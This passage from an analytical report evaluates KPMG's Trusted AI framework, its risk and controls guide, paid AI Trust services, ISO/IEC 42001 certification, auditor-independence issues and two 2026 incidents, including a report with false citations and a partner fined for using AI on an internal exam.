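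| Manage 2.4 | Be ready to replace, disengage or deactivate a system | Security |

These matches support KPMG's claim about the guide, but they do not show that it covers all 72 outcomes. They also show that a company would miss some details by reading only the pillars. For example, the reliability pillar does not include validity, which appears instead as a control under transparency.

### Two controls that follow the EU AI Act

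Two other controls in the guide resemble specific articles of the EU AI Act. In the first, KPMG suggests keeping AI-related documentation for ten years after a system's launch, or for whatever period the applicable law requires. Article 18 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain records, including technical documentation, for the same ten years. Providers are organizations that develop a system, or have it developed, under their own name. A bank that built its own credit-scoring model would normally be the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. KPMG's control is broader because it isn't limited to high-risk systems or particular records.

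The second control is to notify people before a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories by biometric data, such as their faces. Article 50 places a similar duty on organizations that use these systems, with an exception for some law enforcement uses. However, since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that followed KPMG's control and told its staff about an emotion-reading camera could still be breaking the law.

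Under the Act's original timetable, both duties were to start on August 2, 2026, with a later date for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. This would postpone the record-keeping duty but not the notice about emotion recognition. Companies should check the current timetable before relying on the original date for high-risk systems.

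### What the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

One part of KPMG's AI governance has been independently certified. KPMG (2025) announced on December 31 that KPMG International had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification after an assessment by Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body. According to the announcement, it was the first international entity among the Big Four accounting networks to do so. KPMG member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had their own certificates.

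ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit its management system and have senior managers review it. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex. The certification body checks that the management system exists and that people follow it. It may look at the records of individual AI systems as evidence, but it does not certify those systems.

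KPMG's announcement blurs this distinction. It says member firms can use tools such as KPMG Workbench and aIQ Chat "knowing they meet internationally recognized standards". In the same announcement, Konstantin Aushev, a KPMG partner in the Caucasus and Central Asia, more accurately said that the certificate covers KPMG's "global AI management processes".

A certified bank could likewise follow every required procedure and still have a loan model that is unfair to some applicants. The bank would be more likely to notice the unfairness, because it would have to look for such problems and record what it found. But the certificate would not show that the model met KPMG's fairness pillar or any of the other nine.

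The announcement also doesn't give the formal scope of KPMG International's certificate, meaning the activities it covers. Since KPMG International serves no clients, its certificate is of limited use to a company choosing a member firm. KPMG firms operate in 138 countries and territories, but the announcement names certified member firms in only four. A prospective client should ask to see the certificate and scope statement of the firm it plans to hire.

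## How KPMG firms use the framework with clients

KPMG firms offer a free guide that lists risks under each of the framework's ten pillars and suggests controls. They also sell clients services, under the name KPMG AI Trust, for adapting, running and testing those controls. The guide is specific enough for a company to start work with. There is very little public evidence of what the paid services have achieved.

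### The AI Risk and Controls Guide

KPMG's US firm published *Deploying trustworthy AI*, also called the AI Risk and Controls Guide, in 2025 and reissued it in 2026. KPMG calls the contents an "initial inventory" of AI risks. The guide leaves general technology risks to a company's existing controls. KPMG tells readers that they may not need every control in the guide and may need others.

Readers follow four steps: explore the pillars, determine the relevant risk categories, identify control considerations, and write implementation descriptions. A control consideration is a general suggestion, such as assessing a system's outputs periodically. An implementation description turns that suggestion into a control by stating who does what, how often, and what happens if something is wrong.

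Counting the entries in the 2026 tables gives these totals:

| Pillar | Risk categories | Control considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 4 | 18 |
| Data integrity | 1 | 3 |
| Explainability | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness | 1 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 6 |
| Reliability | 2 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 5 |
| Security | 2 | 15 |
| Sustainability | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 86 |

The guide is somewhat smaller than the British matrix of 2018, which had 106 controls. More than half of its suggestions come under accountability, security and reliability, the subjects closest to ordinary IT auditing. Data integrity seems to get little coverage, but KPMG puts some data controls under other principles, such as recording where training data came from (explainability) and checking whether it represents everyone (fairness).

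The guide also has some editing errors. "Threat to Humans", the risk that someone uses AI to endanger life or well-being, appears under security in the overview but under safety in the tables. An entry headed "Copyright infringement" is mostly about a company losing access to its own code. The British edition repeats the title of step two as the title of step four and leaves out the control tables, so its readers get the 18 risk categories but have to find the US edition for the controls.

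### A hypothetical loan model in four steps

Suppose the hypothetical bank from the earlier sections uses the guide for its loan model. In step one, it reads the ten definitions and decides to start with fairness and accountability, because the model could unfairly reject applicants and its accuracy could decline without anyone noticing.

In step two, the bank picks "Harmful Bias in AI Systems" under fairness and "AI Performance Erodes Over Time" under accountability. It sets aside "Unsafe Prompt Engineering", a security category, because applicants fill in a form and never type instructions to the model.

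In step three, it chooses control considerations. For bias, KPMG suggests checking the training data for gaps, testing how the model handles different groups before and after launch, comparing periodic fairness assessments with risk tolerance levels set in advance, and training the people who build the system. For declining performance, it suggests periodic reviews of outputs.

In step four, the bank can copy two of KPMG's sample descriptions. The first requires the system's owner to review a sample of outputs every quarter against the bank's performance and risk indicators. Staff must investigate and resolve any discrepancy above the threshold within five business days, and the system must be taken out of use immediately if the discrepancy is major. The second requires everyone who creates or develops AI systems to take a course on fairness and accessibility each year and score at least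 85% on the test.

An auditor could check both controls from the bank's records. But the bank still has to choose the indicators, the thresholds, the sample size and what counts as "major". Choosing a bias measure is the hardest of these decisions, because reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay it, and in group B, 600 would. In both groups the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 760 applicants from group A (720 + 40) and 620 from group B (540 + 80). If the bank measures how often the model refuses creditworthy people, the groups are equal, at 10% each. If it compares approval rates, they differ by 14 percentage points. The guide does not specify which measure to use or how large a gap to tolerate. The first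 measure is also hard to calculate, since a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

If a quarterly sample included only ten people from group B, the 14-point gap would amount to one or two decisions and could easily be chance. The bank would also struggle to meet the five-day deadline if the training data caused the gap, because it would have to find better data, retrain the model and test it again. It might have to return to manual decisions in the meantime. Under KPMG's sample control, the reviewer is also the system's owner, who may be reluctant to report that it is failing.

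The training control is limited in a more basic way because it tests only what employees know about fairness. The model's fairness depends on its data, its design and the bank's lending policy, so a team could score 100% and still build a model that fails either measure. This control is the only fairness example among the guide's five sample descriptions, so KPMG gives no worked example of a control that measures bias. Six of the pillars have no sample description.

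One of the transparency samples conflicts with the suggestion it is meant to carry out. KPMG suggests telling people about data collection for personalization and letting them opt out. But the sample blocks anyone who does not click "I acknowledge", so people can opt out only by not using the system. A client should compare each sample with the control consideration beside it before copying the text.

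### What KPMG sells

KPMG also offers to do this work for a fee. In the guide, the US firm advertises customized versions, staff training, help with designing and documenting controls, and a service that matches the controls to the stages of the AI lifecycle. KPMG International announced the wider group of services, KPMG AI Trust, in a press release on May 7, 2025. Its stated aim was to help clients make AI reliable, accountable and transparent as they used more of it (KPMG, 2025).

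KPMG's *Deploying trusted and ethical AI at an enterprise level* (2025), a brochure the network issued in October 2025, lists eight services. For seven of them, it also lists additions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. KPMG's *Drive organizational value with confidence* (2025), from the US firm, describes what clients get. The table combines the two.

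| Service | What the client receives | Addition for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies, procedures and an operating model for overseeing AI | Oversight mechanisms and a way to track who is accountable |
| Inventory | A list of all its AI systems | None |
| Risk assessment | A review of how mature its AI program is, or of a model's risks | An assessment of what the agent can do by itself |
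| Regulation and compliance | A compliance program and tests of its models | Compliance plans for autonomous decisions |
| Security | An assessment of its defenses, with processes and tools to detect attacks and recover from them | Monitoring and limits that keep the agent in a protected environment |
| Development and deployment | Processes, controls and technology for managing models from design to use | Methods for monitoring the agent's decisions and permitted actions |
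| System cards | A standard document on each system's development, performance, risks and mitigations | A record of the agent's actions and how it reached its decisions |
| Assurance | Tests of its AI processes and controls, and a report on them | An evaluation of whether the agent stays within acceptable risk limits |

The inventory supports most of the other services, because a company cannot assess systems it does not know it has. KPMG's method then sorts the systems into risk tiers. The bank would probably put its loan model in a high tier and a tool that summarizes meetings in a lower one, and spend more effort on the loan model. The guide suggests sorting each system when a team first proposes it and having a governance committee regularly review the method.

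For the loan model, a system card might record the years the training data covers, the error rates for different groups, a known weakness with self-employed applicants, and the rule that a person reviews those cases. The card would help a new employee or an auditor understand the model quickly, but it would be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

The additions for agents address a real problem. If the bank replaced its model with an agent that could request payslips, query a credit bureau and send refusals, it would have to control those actions as well as the accuracy of the score. But KPMG's brochure has only a sentence or two on each addition and includes no sample controls. The guide's 2026 edition, which came out after the brochure, has no risk category for agents.

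### What AI assurance covers

The US firm expanded its assurance work on September 25, 2025. As Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, reported, the new services fall into four groups:

- risk assessments of AI models, tests of the controls around them, and statistical tests of how they perform;
- model validation, which tests a model's accuracy, its assumptions and its compliance with regulations;
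- reviews of new or updated AI systems for effects on the controls over financial reporting;
- "formal, independent assurance" over AI systems, measured against a defined standard.

Only the last group clearly includes a formal opinion that outsiders might rely on. Most of the standards Bramwell listed as examples were created for other purposes. They included SOC reports, which cover controls at service providers, and FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. An opinion based on either could show that the bank protects the loan model and its data, but would not normally cover the model's fairness. A client that wants an opinion on fairness needs to agree on a suitable standard first, and the pillars are too open-ended to serve as one.

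### The ServiceNow and OneTrust versions

KPMG also builds the framework into software from two other companies. One is ServiceNow, which sells software for managing work inside large organizations. KPMG (2025) describes ServiceNow's AI Control Tower as a central hub for overseeing a company's AI agents, models and workflows. KPMG's *Infusing trust into AI performance* (2024) marketed a combination of the framework and ServiceNow's software a year before KPMG launched AI Trust.

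Clients using the ServiceNow version get an intake process that rates each proposed system's risk, an inventory with KPMG's controls attached, validation before launch, and continuing checks on which regulations apply. KPMG's (2025) brochure for this version also lists system cards and continuous monitoring of risk indicators. Consultants first analyze how the client uses AI, then design a strategy, set up the software and keep adjusting it.

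OneTrust sells software for managing privacy, risk and compliance. *Technology enabled AI Governance* (2025), from KPMG's US firm, presents OneTrust's version, which has tailored intake questionnaires, an inventory, a library of risks and controls, and dashboards that track whether a system is departing from its intended use. It can also bring in information about suppliers, which matters because companies buy most of their AI from others.

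The two products do much the same job, so the choice may depend mainly on which software a client already has. KPMG calls ServiceNow a "global alliance partner", and that relationship is relevant to a client that asks KPMG which product to buy.

Either product would save the bank a lot of paperwork. The loan team would answer a questionnaire, the software would rate the model as high-risk and assign controls, and a dashboard would warn the owner if refusals rose above a set level. But the people who answer the questionnaire want their system approved and may understate its risks. KPMG advertises faster approvals, partly through "re-use of approvals". This is sensible for near-identical systems but risky if, for example, the bank extends a model's approval from mortgages to credit cards, where the applicants may be quite different.

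### Auditor independence

KPMG repeats its 2023 warning about audit clients in the guide and in its AI Trust brochures, but doesn't specify which services it may be barred from selling to those clients. The concern is that auditors would end up judging their own firm's work, which accountants call a self-review threat. For example, if KPMG had designed the loan model and its controls, and the bank used the model's scores to estimate how many loans would go bad, KPMG's auditors would have to decide whether that estimate was sound.

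For companies listed in the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission rules prohibit auditors from acting as a client's management. Auditors also can't design or implement a system that produces information significant to the client's financial statements, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the results. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the client's audit committee must generally approve any permitted non-audit work in advance. These rules could therefore prevent KPMG from providing many of its AI Trust services to a bank it audits, although reviewing how a new system affects financial reporting is close to what auditors already do.

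A similar conflict of interest can arise at companies KPMG does not audit, which its warning does not cover. On the same page of the guide, KPMG offers both to help design and implement AI controls and to test them. If the bank bought both services, a poor test result would reflect badly on KPMG's own design.

The international code of ethics for accountants covers this situation when the testing is a formal assurance engagement, in which the accountant gives a conclusion for others to rely on. The firm must be independent of the client and must not take over management's responsibilities for the subject of the report. It must also remove any self-review threat or reduce it to an acceptable level, for instance by using separate teams. If it can't, it must turn down or end one of the jobs. An advisory review written only for the bank's managers need not meet the same independence requirements,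 even if the tests are identical.

KPMG's AI Trust brochures do not explain how the firm keeps designing controls separate from testing them. The bank's simplest protection is to hire one firm to design the controls and another to test them. KPMG did something similar when it hired an outside body to certify its own AI management system.

### Evidence from clients

KPMG names no clients in its brochures for AI Trust or for the ServiceNow and OneTrust versions. The only outside praise in the OneTrust brochure comes from OneTrust's director of product marketing. The City of Amsterdam, the best-documented client, bought the earlier AI in Control, and no findings from that work seem to be public. No independent evaluation of the framework or the services appears to have been published either.

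Most of the figures KPMG publishes are about demand. In the May 2025 press release, for example, it reported that 82% of leaders expected risk management to be their biggest challenge that year. It would be more useful to know how many systems clients rejected or changed after a risk assessment, or how a model's error rates changed after KPMG's work. Client confidentiality partly explains why KPMG doesn't publish such figures, but it could publish totals without naming anyone.

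KPMG was still marketing the framework in December 2026. It promised "secure, measurable enterprise execution" in publicity for *Enterprise-ready AI* (2026), an article from its South African firm.

### KPMG's own problems with AI

KPMG says it applies the framework to its own work, so its mistakes with AI are also relevant. Two cases that became public in 2026 both involve risks that KPMG advises clients about, though they are weak evidence of typical practice in a network of more than 275,000 people.

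The first was a report on AI agents and customer experience that KPMG International published in October 2025, the same month as its brochure on governing agents. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, examined the report's references. *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) states that only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, and that about half of the cited claims appeared to be false or misattributed. KPMG also misquoted its own research, giving the share of chief executives who ranked AI as their top investment priority as 55% when its survey found 71%.

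GPTZero had a product to promote, but the Financial Times checked several of its findings. UBS, the bank, told the newspaper that the report's claims about its AI agents were "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and NHS Greater Manchester also disputed KPMG's claims about them. KPMG took the report down while reviewing how it was produced, and said that the firm "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously".

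We don't know whether anyone broke KPMG's AI rules, because the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). If staff did use an AI tool, they neglected the guide's recommendation to warn users that outputs may be wrong and urge them to review the results critically. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* describes similar errors in reports by KPMG's competitors Deloitte and EY.

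The second case was a clear breach of the rules. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal course about AI. The partner had uploaded training materials to an AI platform to help answer questions and had to retake the test, according to *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. The partner was a registered company auditor, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The firm had found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal exams since July 2025, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner*.

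Andrew Yates, KPMG Australia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that AI use in training and tests was "a very hard thing to get on top of". He said the firm took breaches seriously and was looking for ways to strengthen its approach. The firm plans to report such cases in its annual results. Cheating there predates these AI tools. In 2021 the US audit regulator fined the firm $450,000 after its auditors cheated on internal tests (Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*).

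This is a problem for any client that copies the guide's 85% pass mark. KPMG Australia introduced monitoring tools in 2024 to detect AI use in tests, but the guide's sample training control has no such check. The bank would have to add one to be sure that its employees answered the questions themselves.
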